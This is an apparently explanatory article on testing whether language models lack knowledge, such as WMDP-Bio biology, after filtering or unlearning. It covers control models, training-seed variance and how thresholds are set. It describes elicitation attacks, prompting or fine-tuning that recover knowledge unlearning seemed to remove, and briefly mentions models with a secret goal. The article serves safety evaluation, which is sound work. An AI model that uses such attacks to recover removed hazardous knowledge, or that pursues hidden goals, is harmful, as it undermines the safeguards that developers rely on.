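# Seed-to-seed variance among control models and the setting of thresholds for knowledge-absence tests

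## Testing whether a model lacks knowledge, and why control models are needed

An absence test scores a language model on a body of knowledge, and the knowledge counts as present if the score exceeds a threshold. Developers need such tests to check whether they have kept a model ignorant of something, such as laboratory methods for making a virus more infectious. To make a model ignorant, they can filter the relevant text out of the training data, or they can train on everything and then apply unlearning, which changes the trained model so that it behaves as if some data had not been in its training set.

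In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical tokens (words or pieces of words) from the training data of a series of models. The largest models lost as much medical ability as they would have from a 7,000-fold cut in training compute. Even such a model would still get some score on a medical test, so testers must decide which scores count as ignorance. That decision can matter in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy. The essay *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* argues that robust ignorance would permit safety cases based on inability, because a model that lacks the details it needs to cause a harm can do only limited damage, even if it has a secret goal.

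A model can do fairly well on a test about a subject it was never trained on, so a raw score can't show whether it lacks the knowledge. Testers therefore compare its score with that of a control model, which was trained without the knowledge. The best controls are never-exposed, meaning that their developers left the knowledge out of the data from the first training step rather than including it and then trying to make the model forget it. Two never-exposed models from the same recipe can still score differently because each run depends on a training seed, the number that fixes the run's random choices (chiefly the initial weights and the order or packing of the data). The spread of these scores determines where testers must set the threshold for judging that a model lacks the knowledge.

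### From a body of knowledge to a verdict

A tester first specifies the knowledge to test for, usually as a set of questions. WMDP-Bio, for instance, is a public benchmark of 1,273 four-option biology questions. Experts wrote the questions as a harmless stand-in for knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon.

The simplest score is multiple-choice accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly. Another score comes from a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations (the numbers its layers compute) as input. The tester records the activations while the model reads, say, true and false statements on the subject, trains the probe to tell the two apart, and measures its accuracy on new statements. The tester can also use an elicitation attack, which tries to draw knowledge out of the model by prompting, by fine-tuning (a short round of further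 training) or by changing its activations. The score is then the model's accuracy after the attack.

Attacks matter because plain questioning misses knowledge that no longer appears in a model's answers. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) built sets of facts in which knowing some facts should not help with guessing the others. They applied unlearning methods to a model, retrained it on some of the facts and tested it on the rest. Unlearning had lowered the model's accuracy, but for facts from pretraining (a model's long initial training), retraining brought accuracy on the remaining facts back close to its original level, so most of the information had stayed in the weights. Accuracy after retraining remained high even when the unlearning was strong enough to reduce the model's score on material it was meant to keep to 25%.

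Scoring rules can affect the result of an absence test as much as the attack does. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) describes a run on a video benchmark that scored 17.3 under the benchmark's own scoring program and 50.8 under a more tolerant one. In nearly two thirds of its answers, the model had put the letter in parentheses, which the official program does not accept. An absence test using that program would have wrongly concluded that the model lacked knowledge because of how it formatted its answers. The model under test and its controls need the same questions, the same attack and the same scoring.

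The tester then concludes that the model has the knowledge if the score is above the threshold, and draws no such conclusion otherwise.

### Two kinds of error

The null hypothesis, which stands until the evidence overturns it, is that the model was never exposed to the knowledge. It refers to exposure rather than ignorance because a developer can train a never-exposed model and see how it scores, and there is no other way to produce a model known to lack the knowledge.

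A false positive is a model without the knowledge that the test declares to have it. A false negative is a model with the knowledge that the test fails to flag. Write *S* for the score and *c* for the threshold. The two error rates are then

- false-positive rate: α(*c*) = P(*S* > *c* | never exposed)
- false-negative rate: β(*c*) = P(*S* ≤ *c* | has the knowledge)

As *c* rises, α can only fall or stay level and β can only rise or stay level. Suppose, as an invented example, that never-exposed models score 40% on average with a standard deviation of 4 points, that models with the knowledge score 50% with a standard deviation of 5, and that both sets of scores follow bell curves. For 100 models of each kind, two possible thresholds give these results:

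| | Test declares knowledge present | Test does not declare it present |
|---|---|---|
| **Never exposed** | False positives: 16 at a threshold of 44%, 2 at 48% | Correct: 84 at 44%, 98 at 48% |
| **Has the knowledge** | Correct: 88 at 44%, 66 at 48% | False negatives: 12 at 44%, 34 at 48% |

Raising the threshold by 4 points clears 14 more never-exposed models but misses 22 more models that have the knowledge. Only a test that pushes the two groups' scores further apart can reduce both errors at once. Which error is worse depends on the use. A developer about to publish a model's weights may worry more about a false negative, where the test misses knowledge the model has, because nobody can recall the copies. After a false positive, the developer loses a sound model and may have to train another.

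The false positive rate, α, depends only on how never-exposed models score, so a tester can hold it to a chosen level without testing any models that have the knowledge. The tester needs those models to estimate how often the test misses knowledge that is present.

### Why chance level is the wrong threshold

A threshold set at chance, the expected score of blind guessing (25% with four options), is too low. A model that guesses blindly will score above 25% about half the time by luck. Adding a margin of a few points accounts for luck, but not for never-exposed models that do better than guessing, so control models are still needed.

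Some of their advantage comes from the way people write questions. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. They also found that three existing language models scored between 50% and 55% when given the four options without the question. Memorization of the benchmark probably doesn't explain the result for at least one of the three, because its reported training data end in December 2023, three months before the benchmark's release. The researchers then dropped the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868.

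Random guessing on 868 four-option questions gives an average score of 25%, with a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75 / 868), or about 1.5 points, so a guesser would seldom score above 28%. O'Brien and colleagues trained two 6.9-billion-parameter models on data filtered to remove the biology being tested, yet the models scored about 34% and 35%, at least six standard deviations above chance. Some relevant text may have slipped through the filter, but the models seem to have beaten chance mainly because they could see the answer options. When the researchers hid the options and had the models rate each candidate answer separately, on a slightly different selection of questions, the scores dropped to between 24% and 27%.

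Models also work out answers. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined the written reasoning of models that saw only the answer options. The models sometimes relied on shallow cues, but sometimes they tried to reconstruct the missing question and answer it. On the science benchmark ARC, the reconstructed question matched the real one in meaning 83% of the time when the final answer was right, and 9% of the time when it was wrong. The study could not rule out that the models had seen the questions in training. If they had not, the reconstruction was inference from related knowledge, and no cleaning of the answer options will prevent it.

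Video benchmarks are unusually well suited to testing for missing knowledge, since a model that has not received the video has no direct way to know what happens in it. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* found that models without the video still beat chance on all six benchmarks tested, by 12 to 28 points on five of them. A simple rule based on the wording of questions and options gained only 3 to 10 points. When the researchers also withheld the question, accuracy fell to roughly chance. The models evidently combined the question with what they already knew about the world.

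### What a model learns during the attack

An elicitation attack that involves training can also raise a model's score by teaching it something new, which may be no more than how to exploit the test. Prompting with the options alone yields up to 70% on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reached 87% by fine-tuning on the options alone. The same fine-tuning reached 93% on GoldenSwag, a cleaned version that better resists options-only prompting. A question set that resists shortcuts before an attack may therefore not resist them afterwards. However, practice with the format does not always inflate scores much. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model on nearly 99,000 general multiple-choice documents, its score on the 868 questions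 rose by only 2 points, and the unfiltered model gained about as much.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) measured how fine-tuning on the forbidden subject itself affects a control model that was never trained on the skill under test, which they called the oracle. They trained two models of 300 million parameters for 1,000 steps each. The reference model was trained on English text and problems in all four operations of arithmetic. For the oracle, more English text replaced the multiplication and division problems, so it was trained on addition and subtraction but not on the two operations tested. Before any attack, the reference model solved about 87% of multiplication and division problems.

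The attack was 500 steps of fine-tuning on multiplication and division mixed with English, about 2 million tokens in all. Lee and colleagues repeated it at ten learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights) and took the best result at each point, as a determined attacker would. The oracle reached about 50% under this attack.

The model must produce the numerical answers here itself, so blind guessing would score next to nothing. A tester who set the threshold near chance would have concluded that the oracle already knew how to multiply, when it had learned during the test. The design made learning easy because the problems used whole numbers from 1 to 20, which allow only 400 different multiplications. Fine-tuning could teach much of the table directly, and the oracle could build on its knowledge of addition. A test in the manner of Deeb and Roger, in which the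 training facts carry no information about the test facts, should leave a control much less to gain. Attacking a control would show how much less.

### One control, one number

Suppose a tester sets the threshold at the oracle's score of 50% and then attacks another model, which scores 55%. If oracles trained with other seeds would all score within a point of 50%, the extra 5 points are strong evidence of prior knowledge. If their scores would range from 40% to 60%, the extra 5 points mean very little. The tester can't tell which is the case from a single oracle's score.

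The oracle's score is one draw from the distribution of scores that the same recipe and attack would produce over all training seeds. The false-positive rate α(*c*) is the share of that distribution above *c*, and one draw is not enough to estimate the distribution's width. If the threshold is the score of a single control, another never-exposed model trained with the same recipe and a new seed is, ties aside, as likely to score above it as below it, because the two models differ only in their seeds. The false-positive rate, averaged over possible controls, is therefore one half.

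Measuring the spread between seeds requires more training runs, or a sound substitute for them. Testing a single control on more questions estimates that model's score more precisely, but does not show how a model trained from another seed would have scored. Repeating the attack on the same control shows only how much the attack varies, because the training run stays fixed.

A score above a well-placed threshold is evidence against the null hypothesis, but a score below it shows only that the test could not distinguish the model from its controls. The knowledge may be absent, or the test may have too little power to detect it. Lee and colleagues trained the reference model, which could multiply, to copy the oracle's outputs until the two models' predictions almost coincided. An absence test based on outputs alone would not have distinguished them. But under the fine-tuning attack, the copy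 recovered multiplication and division far faster than the oracle did. A freshly initialised model trained on the same outputs learned them at about the oracle's pace.

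## What a change of random seed changes

Two control models trained with the same recipe can score differently because of chance in training or in measurement. Repeating the attack on one control shows only the measurement noise, so the tester needs to know the size of each source as well as the total.

### What the seed fixes

Training starts from random weights, which the seed determines. In BERT, an early language model from Google, these weights come from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02. The seed usually also determines the order of the training text. If training uses dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step, the seed determines those parts too.

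In some codebases, a new seed changes the training sequences themselves. Models train on sequences of fixed length, so the program joins documents end to end and cuts the result into pieces, a step called packing. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) describes a suite of small language models whose training program shuffles the documents before packing them. Each new seed therefore puts different documents next to each other and cuts them in different places, so the resulting sequences are unique to that seed.

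Changing the seed setting can also change less than a tester expects. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) describes a training program that passed the seed to the initial weights and dropout but not to the data shuffler, so all three runs in each group saw the data in the same order. Three of the released PolyPythias models were supposed to combine new initial weights with the data order of the original model, Pythia-160M. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found from the saved checkpoints (snapshots of the weights during training) that the original's starting weights had replaced the new ones by step 1. Anyone who borrows such models as controls should compare their earliest checkpoints first.

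Changing only the initial weights, or only the data order, seems to produce nearly as much spread as changing both. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the loss of five 300-million-parameter models for each condition, where a lower loss means better prediction of text. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 with new initial weights, 0.0072 with a new data order and 0.0082 with both. If the two effects were independent and additive, changing both would have given √(0.0076² + 0.0072²), or about 0.0105. The shortfall could be chance, since a standard deviation estimated from five runs can easily be off by a factor of two. Benchmark accuracy also varies when only the initial weights change. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports substantial differences between 1.3-billion-parameter models that saw the same data in the same order.

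The two parts of the seed can also interact. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained very small models on statements about the positions of cities, then fine-tuned them on a new geometry task and tested them on combinations of cities left out of the fine-tuning. Using ten seeds, they trained a model for every pairing of one seed's initial weights with another's data order. A seed's original score predicted neither how its initial weights did with other data orders (a correlation of −0.12) nor how its data order did with other initial weights (0.02). The best seed scored about 0.41, but its initial weights averaged 0.15 with the other data orders, and its data order averaged 0.18 with the other initial weights. Yang and Park trained each pairing only once, so some of this may be noise that the seed doesn't control. Still,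 a tester who varies only one part samples only some of the models that the recipe can produce, so it is safer to vary both.

### Noise that remains when the seed is fixed

Repeating a run with the same seed does not usually reproduce the same model. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change a sum. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 if it adds from the left, because each 0.4 is rounded away. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. Graphics processors (GPUs) differ in the number and size of their computing units, so they split large sums differently and get slightly different results. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) explains that users can force repeatable arithmetic within one GPU design but not between designs.

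These tiny differences grow during training. In the experiments of *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), runs on a CPU gave identical predictions once the researchers fixed every random choice. On a GPU, with the same choices fixed, the weights diverged within 100 steps, and the finished models disagreed on a significant share of their predictions. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) attributes this growth to the training process, which turns a small change in the starting weights into a large change in the final ones. Noise from low-level software libraries could matter as much as a new set of starting weights.

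The three mislabelled Pythia models had the original's initial weights and data order, but by the last of 143,000 steps, their weights were about as far from the original's as those of models trained on a different data order. Tang and colleagues traced the initial difference to a single gradient (the computed direction for one weight update) left over in the optimizer's running averages. Similarly, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, repeated a run from its own seed. The resulting models' prompt-by-prompt behavior correlated at 0.844, compared with 0.814 for runs with different seeds and 0.985 for copies of a single run.

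Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, measured how much hardware contributes to the variation among image classifiers. The standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.02 with fixed seeds and 0.027 with different ones. They describe this as nearly 74% of the standard deviation, but the variances (squared standard deviations) of independent sources are what add up, so hardware noise accounts for (0.02/0.027)², or about 55%, of the variance.

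A threshold should allow for hardware noise, because the noise will also have affected the training of any model the tester later examines. Training each control with a new seed on ordinary hardware includes this noise automatically. In the formulas below, the training seed *S* therefore stands for everything random in a training run, including hardware noise.

### Noise from the measurement

A probe has its own random seed if it starts from random weights or sees its training examples in random order. A fine-tuning attack also has its own seed, and a prompting attack involves chance whenever the model samples its answers.

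Changing only the fine-tuning seed can shift a benchmark score by several points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model of about 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek three times, each with a different seed but otherwise the same setup. The three versions scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same benchmark. This range of 7.7 points is larger than the ±3.4 points that the researchers attributed to the choice of 1,000 questions. They were teaching the model rather than attacking it, but an attack by fine-tuning involves the same random choices. The estimated standard deviation was 4.4 points, but three runs are too few to estimate it precisely, and the 95% interval was 2.3 to 27.7.

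The set of questions adds noise because it is finite. If a model answers each of *n* independent questions correctly with probability *p*, the standard error of its accuracy is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For 400 four-option questions at chance level this gives √(0.25 × 0.75/400), or about 2.2 points. Halving it takes four times as many questions.

Part of this error drops out of a comparison if every model answers the same questions. Suppose the tester happens to pick an easy set. The model under test scores higher than it would on an average set, but so do the controls, and the difference between them changes little. For a tested model and one control, write *X* and *Y* for their results on a question, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The variance of the difference between their accuracies due to the choice of questions is

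[var(*X*) + var(*Y*) − 2 cov(*X*, *Y*)]/*n*.

The covariance between two models' scores is positive when they tend to succeed on the same questions, and zero when they answer separate question sets. If two models each score 40% on separate sets of 400 questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 3.5 points. If they share one set of 400 and their results have a correlation of 0.5, it falls to about 2.4 points.

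A shared question set does not remove the luck in each model's own guesses. If two models guess blindly and independently, their scores have no covariance, so sharing the questions does not help. If all the controls guess blindly on 400 questions, their scores will have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points even if training made no difference to what they know. The observed spread of control scores already includes this luck, so a tester who bases a threshold on that spread should not add the binomial error again.

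### Splitting the variance

Let *Z* be the score of a control on a fixed set of questions, after one run of the probe or attack. The law of total variance divides its variance into two parts:

var(*Z*) = var(E[*Z*|*S*]) + E[var(*Z*|*S*)].

E[*Z*|*S*] is the average score that one trained control would get over endless repeats of the attack. The first term measures how much this average differs from one control to another. The second is the variance between repeats of the attack on the same control, averaged over controls. An invented example with three controls and three attack runs on each, scored in percent, shows the difference:

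| | Attack run 1 | Attack run 2 | Attack run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Control A** | 39 | 40 | 41 | 40 |
| **Control B** | 44 | 45 | 46 | 45 |
| **Control C** | 35 | 36 | 37 | 36 |

The standard deviation is 1 point within each row and about 4.5 points across the three row averages. A tester who has only control A will keep getting scores near 40, even after repeating the attack a hundred times. Every repeat holds *S* fixed, so the repeats estimate var(*Z*|*S*) for that control and contain no information about var(E[*Z*|*S*]). To this tester, control B's score of 45 would look like overwhelming evidence of knowledge, even though B also lacks that knowledge.

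The same split shows how to spend a fixed number of attacks. Call the first term σ²_S and the second σ²_A. If a tester runs *J* attacks on each of *I* controls, the variance of the overall average is

σ²_S/*I* + σ²_A/(*IJ*).

Running more attacks on each control reduces only the error contributed by σ_A. If σ_S is 4 points and σ_A is 2, the standard error is 4.0 points with twelve attacks on one control, but 1.3 points with one attack on each of twelve controls.

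Yang and Park measured both terms with their small models. They fine-tuned seven models, each from a different training seed, using fourteen fine-tuning seeds per model. The training seed accounted for 89.9% of the variance in scores, but they had chosen the seven models to cover the range from poor to excellent, which inflates that share. A second grid, with 43 randomly chosen training seeds and ten fine-tuning seeds each, gave a fairer estimate of 73.6%. The effect of the fine-tuning seed also depended on the model. In the first grid, the gap between the best and worst of fourteen runs was 0.03 for one training seed and 0.21 for another. Testing a single control can therefore give a wrong estimate even of the attack's noise.

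These shares come from tiny models on an artificial task. The attack's share may not always be small, since changing only the fine-tuning seed in the Greek experiment produced a 7.7-point range.

### Eleven training seeds against eleven unlearning seeds

Research on unlearning has often ignored the first term. Researchers usually train one model, run the unlearning method on it several times with different unlearning seeds, and report the spread of the results. If *Z* is now the accuracy after unlearning, this estimates var(*Z*|*S* = *s*₁), where *s*₁ is the one training seed. *On the Limitation of Evaluating Machine Unlearning* (Lanyon, Finke and colleagues, 2025) compared this practice with using many training seeds, which estimates var(*Z*).

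The researchers trained image classifiers on CIFAR, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, and used five unlearning methods to make them forget a class of image. They measured accuracy on the images to be forgotten and on the rest. To follow the usual practice, they ran unlearning on one trained model with eleven different seeds. For the alternative, they trained eleven models and ran unlearning once on each.

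Two of the five methods, SSD and its variant LFSSD, are deterministic, which means they always produce the same unlearned model from the same trained model. Their eleven results were therefore identical under the usual practice, but they varied widely across eleven training seeds. The second term of the decomposition is zero for both methods, so all of their variance comes from training.

Some absence tests carry the same risk. If an exact solver fits the probe, or the model answers the prompt by always choosing its most likely next token, repeating the test on one control will give nearly the same score every time, even if scores vary widely between controls.

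The usual practice can also overestimate the spread. If the unlearning method's results vary unusually widely on the model trained with *s*₁, var(*Z*|*S* = *s*₁) can be larger than var(*Z*). The average over training seeds, E[var(*Z*|*S*)], cannot be larger, because it is one of two nonnegative terms that add up to var(*Z*). But a tester with one trained model cannot tell whether that model is typical.

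Lanyon and colleagues made only one comparison of this kind for each dataset and model. They found similar problems in a document-ranking system but did not test language models. The variance formula holds for any kind of model, but the size of the spread has to be measured for each kind.

### Resampling seeds and questions together

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, released 25 versions of BERT that differ in their initial weights and data order. They also devised the Multi-Bootstrap, a method for estimating how uncertain an average over such models is when both the seeds and the test questions are samples. A bootstrap imitates the collection of new data by drawing repeatedly from the data already in hand. For *n* controls and *m* questions, the Multi-Bootstrap works as follows:

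1. Put the answers in a grid, with a row for each question and a column for each control.
2. Draw *n* columns at random with replacement, so that some controls appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Separately, draw *m* rows in the same way.
4. Compute each drawn control's score on the drawn questions, and average the scores.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, for example 1,000. The spread of the resulting averages approximates the uncertainty of the original average.

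If each control has several probe or attack runs, the tester averages over them within each draw. To compare two recipes, the tester subtracts one recipe's average from the other's in each draw. If the models come in pairs, as when one recipe continues the training of the other's models, both averages use the same drawn seeds. Otherwise the tester draws seeds separately for each recipe but uses the same questions for both. The *p*-value for an improvement is the share of draws in which the difference is negative.

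Sellam and colleagues tried the method on Winogender, a set of sentences about 60 occupations, which tests whether a system uses gender stereotypes to link pronouns to occupations. They trained small classifiers, in effect probes, on each BERT model's activations to decide whom a pronoun refers to. The bias score is the correlation, across occupations, between a classifier's gender bias for an occupation and that occupation's gender balance in US labor statistics.

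They used this score to compare two ways of reducing bias, both using text from an earlier study in which Webster and colleagues had randomly swapped gendered pronouns. Giving the 25 existing models extra training on this text led to an average score of 0.256, while training 25 new models on it from the start led to 0.192. The *p*-value for the difference was 0.005 when they resampled only the seeds, 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations, and 0.132 when they resampled both, so the apparently clear advantage of training from the start could easily have been chance.

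The Multi-Bootstrap needs a reasonable number of seeds, because its mathematical guarantee holds only for large samples and it can resample only the controls that the tester trained. It also measures the uncertainty of an average, whereas an absence test is applied to individual models. Training enough controls makes the average very precise but does not reduce the scatter among individual controls. When one side of a comparison has only one model, Sellam and colleagues recommend reporting where its score falls relative to the multi-seed results and interpreting this cautiously.

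### When one seed stands apart

The Winogender scores also show that a probe's result can depend strongly on the training seed. All 25 original models resolved the pronouns with similar accuracy (62.6±1.2%), but their bias scores, from the same classifiers and sentences, ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7.

Some of that range came from the classifiers, since Sellam and colleagues had trained five per model with different seeds. To separate this from the effect of the pretraining seed, they averaged the five scores for each model, which gave 0.45±0.11 across the 25 models. To estimate what the spread would be if the pretraining seed did not matter, they repeatedly drew five scores at random from the whole pool, regardless of model. The averages of these groups came to 0.45±0.05.

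The real groups had (0.11/0.05)², or nearly five times, the variance of the random ones. With five classifiers per model, we would expect a ratio of about five if the classifier's seed had no effect. Most of the variance therefore came from the BERT models, though the exact share is uncertain because the published figures are rounded.

Averages over five classifiers per model were still somewhat noisy. When the researchers trained 25 classifiers for each of five models, the averages for four of the models moved closer together. The model from seed 1 remained an outlier, with an average score of 0.571 against 0.368 for seed 0. The Multi-Bootstrap gave a *p*-value of 0.009 for this difference of 0.203. The researchers singled out seed 1 after looking at several models, so that *p*-value probably overstates the evidence somewhat.

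Both models had the same training recipe. If a tester had used only the seed 0 model as a control, 25 runs of the probe would have given a precise estimate of its score, and the seed 1 model would have looked as if it had been trained on different data.

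## How much scores differ between pretraining seeds

The bias scores on Winogender are an extreme case. On most large benchmarks, models that differ only in training seed score within about three points of each other. But these models often choose different answers to the same question, and on small or narrow tests their scores can differ by eight points or even twenty. Absence tests are usually narrow, so a tester who estimates the spread from large benchmarks may set the threshold too low.

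### Averages over large benchmarks

The PolyPythias suite has ten models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens of English text. Van der Wal and colleagues tested them on eight benchmarks. Models of every size did no better than guessing on four of these, including ARC-Challenge, the harder set of ARC's science questions. On the other four, accuracy was generally consistent between seeds, except for two 410-million-parameter runs whose training became unstable.

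The published graphs show this spread as an interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the ten models. It leaves out the highest control scores, which a threshold depends on. The models are public, so a tester can rescore all ten and look at the extremes.

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) published standard deviations for larger models in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. They trained ten 7-billion-parameter models with Meta's Llama 2 architecture on 210 billion tokens each. The runs differed in their initial weights but used the same data order. The models are weak by today's standards and solved only 4% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8k. The table gives some of the results in percentage points. The last column is the standard error from having a finite set of questions, calculated by dividing the researchers' 95% margin by 1.96.

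| Benchmark | Questions | Average score | Standard deviation between seeds | Standard error from the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HellaSwag** | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| **MMLU, rating answer texts** | 14,042 | 37.5 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| **TriviaQA** | 11,313 | 42.7 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| **MMLU, choosing a letter** | 14,042 | 25.9 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| **ARC-Challenge** | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
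| **BIG-Bench Hard** | 6,511 | 29.1 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| **HumanEval** | 164 | 11.9 | 1.11 | 2.03 |
| **COPA** | 100 | 78.8 | 2.15 | 4.23 |

The study covered 13 benchmarks, one of them in two formats, and the standard deviation between seeds was below 1 point in 12 of the 14 cases. The two exceptions, COPA (a test of cause and effect) and HumanEval (a set of programming problems), have the fewest questions. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the best and worst of ten models will typically be about 2.5 points apart.

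Question format also affects how much scores differ between seeds. In the standard form of MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, the model sees lettered options and picks a letter. These models scored near chance in that format. When they rated the text of each answer instead, the average rose by nearly 12 points and the standard deviation fell from 0.57 to 0.22. A model that can't yet use the letters may pick one letter more often than the others, and its score then depends on how often that letter is correct. Never-exposed controls that score near chance could vary for the same reason, which is an argument for having them rate the answer texts.

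Madaan and colleagues also suggest comparing models by a continuous score, such as the probability that a model gives the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, the ratio of the average score to its standard deviation between seeds was 46 for accuracy and 382 for probability. But most of the average probability is what a model with no knowledge would get, about 0.25 on four-option questions. Measured from chance, the models' average rises only from 17 standard deviations by accuracy to 26 by probability. On the version of MMLU with answer texts, it falls from 101 to 50. Switching to probabilities will therefore not reliably make an absence test sharper.

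Three runs published in September 2026 gave similar results. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) studied whether a short warm-up on artificial data improves later training. To check how much their results depended on the seed, they ran their ordinary recipe, without the warm-up, on three seeds, each with different initial weights and data order. The models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 21 billion tokens of Marin, a data mixture of mostly web text.

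The three models averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 across ten benchmarks of reading, science, common sense and word prediction. The estimated standard deviation is 0.25 points, but with only three runs its 95% interval is 0.13 to 1.6. Scores on individual benchmarks varied more, from 47.0 to 47.7 on HellaSwag and from 32.0 to 34.0 on OpenBookQA, a set of 500 science questions.

These figures probably understate the spread between finished models. Yamaguchi and colleagues averaged each model's scores over six checkpoints from the second half of training, which removes some of the noise in a single checkpoint's scores. A developer will usually want to test one finished model, so the controls' scores should come from single checkpoints too.

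### Single answers

Two models can have the same score and still get different questions right. The simplest measure of how similar their answers are is the share of questions on which they agree, but two models that guess blindly among four options will agree on a quarter of the questions by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement, and *p*ₑ is the share expected if the two models answered independently, given how often each one chooses each option. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance.

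As an invented example, suppose two models answer 200 four-option questions, and each chooses every option equally often, so that *p*ₑ is 0.25. If they give the same answer to 125 questions, *p*ₒ is 0.625, and kappa is (0.625 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.5. Their results could look like this:

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A right** | 80 | 20 |
| **Model A wrong** | 20 | 80 (both give the same wrong answer to 45) |

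Both models score exactly 50%, yet they give different answers to 75 of the 200 questions.

Van der Wal and colleagues compared each PolyPythias model with the seed-0 model of the same size and found agreement (kappa) of about 0.5. Agreement was highest, at about 0.7, around step 1,000 of training, when the models had only just begun to do better than chance. The researchers suspect that the models were all making the same mistakes at that point. Kappa had fallen to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. Over the same period, each model's answers kept getting closer to its own final answers, but no closer to those of the seed-0 model.

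A tester should therefore be careful about drawing conclusions from individual questions. In the example, model B correctly answers 20 questions that model A gets wrong. If A were the only control, those 20 answers might look like evidence that B had seen the material, although neither model had seen it.

Models agree more when they have learned a task well. Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned their 25 BERT models on MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Models from different pretraining seeds gave the same label 90.1% of the time, which is a kappa of about 0.85 if the three labels are equally common. Much of this agreement follows from accuracy alone, because two models that are each right 84% of the time must agree on at least 68% of the questions.

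Fine-tuning caused much of the disagreement between models. Models that shared a pretraining seed but had different fine-tuning seeds disagreed on 6.4% of the MNLI questions, about two thirds of the 9.9% rate when the pretraining seed differed too. An elicitation attack that involves fine-tuning could also change individual answers, even when total scores barely change.

### Why averages can be stable when answers are not

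The differences between two models' answers partly cancel out in the total. For a fixed set of *n* questions, let *X*ᵢ be 1 if a control answers question *i* correctly and 0 otherwise, and let *p*ᵢ be the share of all possible training seeds that would produce a model that gets it right. The variance of the control's score *Z* is then

var(*Z*) = [Σᵢ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ cov(*X*ᵢ, *X*ⱼ)]/*n*².

The first sum covers chance variation on individual questions. Each of its *n* terms is at most 1/4, so after division by *n*² it contributes at most 1/(4*n*). For 10,000 questions, the resulting standard deviation is at most half a percentage point. The second sum covers changes that affect many questions together, such as when one seed produces a model that is better at physics. It has *n*(*n* − 1) terms, so adding more questions of the same kind doesn't eliminate its contribution.

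Madaan and colleagues scored their ten models on sets of 100 questions that earlier researchers had chosen to represent whole benchmarks. If all of the spread in scores came from luck on single questions, cutting HellaSwag from 10,042 questions to 100 should multiply the standard deviation by about √100, or 10. It rose by almost exactly that much, from 0.21 to 2.06 points. On ARC-Challenge, the same reasoning predicts a factor of 3.4, but the standard deviation rose only from 0.80 to 1.80 points, a factor of about 2.3. Some of the spread on ARC-Challenge therefore seems to come from changes that affect many questions at once.

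A statistical correction intended to make the short sets more accurate brought the average scores for HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge closer to those on the full benchmarks, but the standard deviations between seeds rose slightly further, to 2.42 for HellaSwag and 1.86 for ARC-Challenge. Anyone who shortens an absence test should expect scores to vary more between seeds, and should set the threshold from the controls' scores on the short version.

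Luck on individual questions can't make the standard deviation between seeds larger than the standard error in the last column of the benchmark table. That error is calculated as if every question were equally hard, which gives the largest variation that luck could produce. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the standard deviation is 0.87 points and the standard error is 0.55, so the models must have differed in ways that affected many questions together. The same is true of MMLU with letters, where a preference for one letter would have that effect.

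Madaan and colleagues correctly note that the variation between seeds is generally well below the 95% margin for a single model. But this comparison makes the variation look less important than it is, because the margin is almost twice the standard error. On TriviaQA, for instance, the standard deviation between seeds is about half the 95% margin but slightly larger than the standard error.

PolyPythias also shows that some seeds are better than others across several tasks. van der Wal and colleagues rescaled the scores on each of four benchmarks to a variance of 1 and averaged the four results for each model. These averages would have a variance of 0.25 if a model's scores on the four benchmarks were unrelated, and 1 if they always rose and fell together. At the four model sizes without unstable runs, the variance was between 0.58 and 0.84, so models that did well on one benchmark tended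 to do well on the others. Averaging over several tests therefore reduces the spread between seeds by less than it would if the scores were unrelated.

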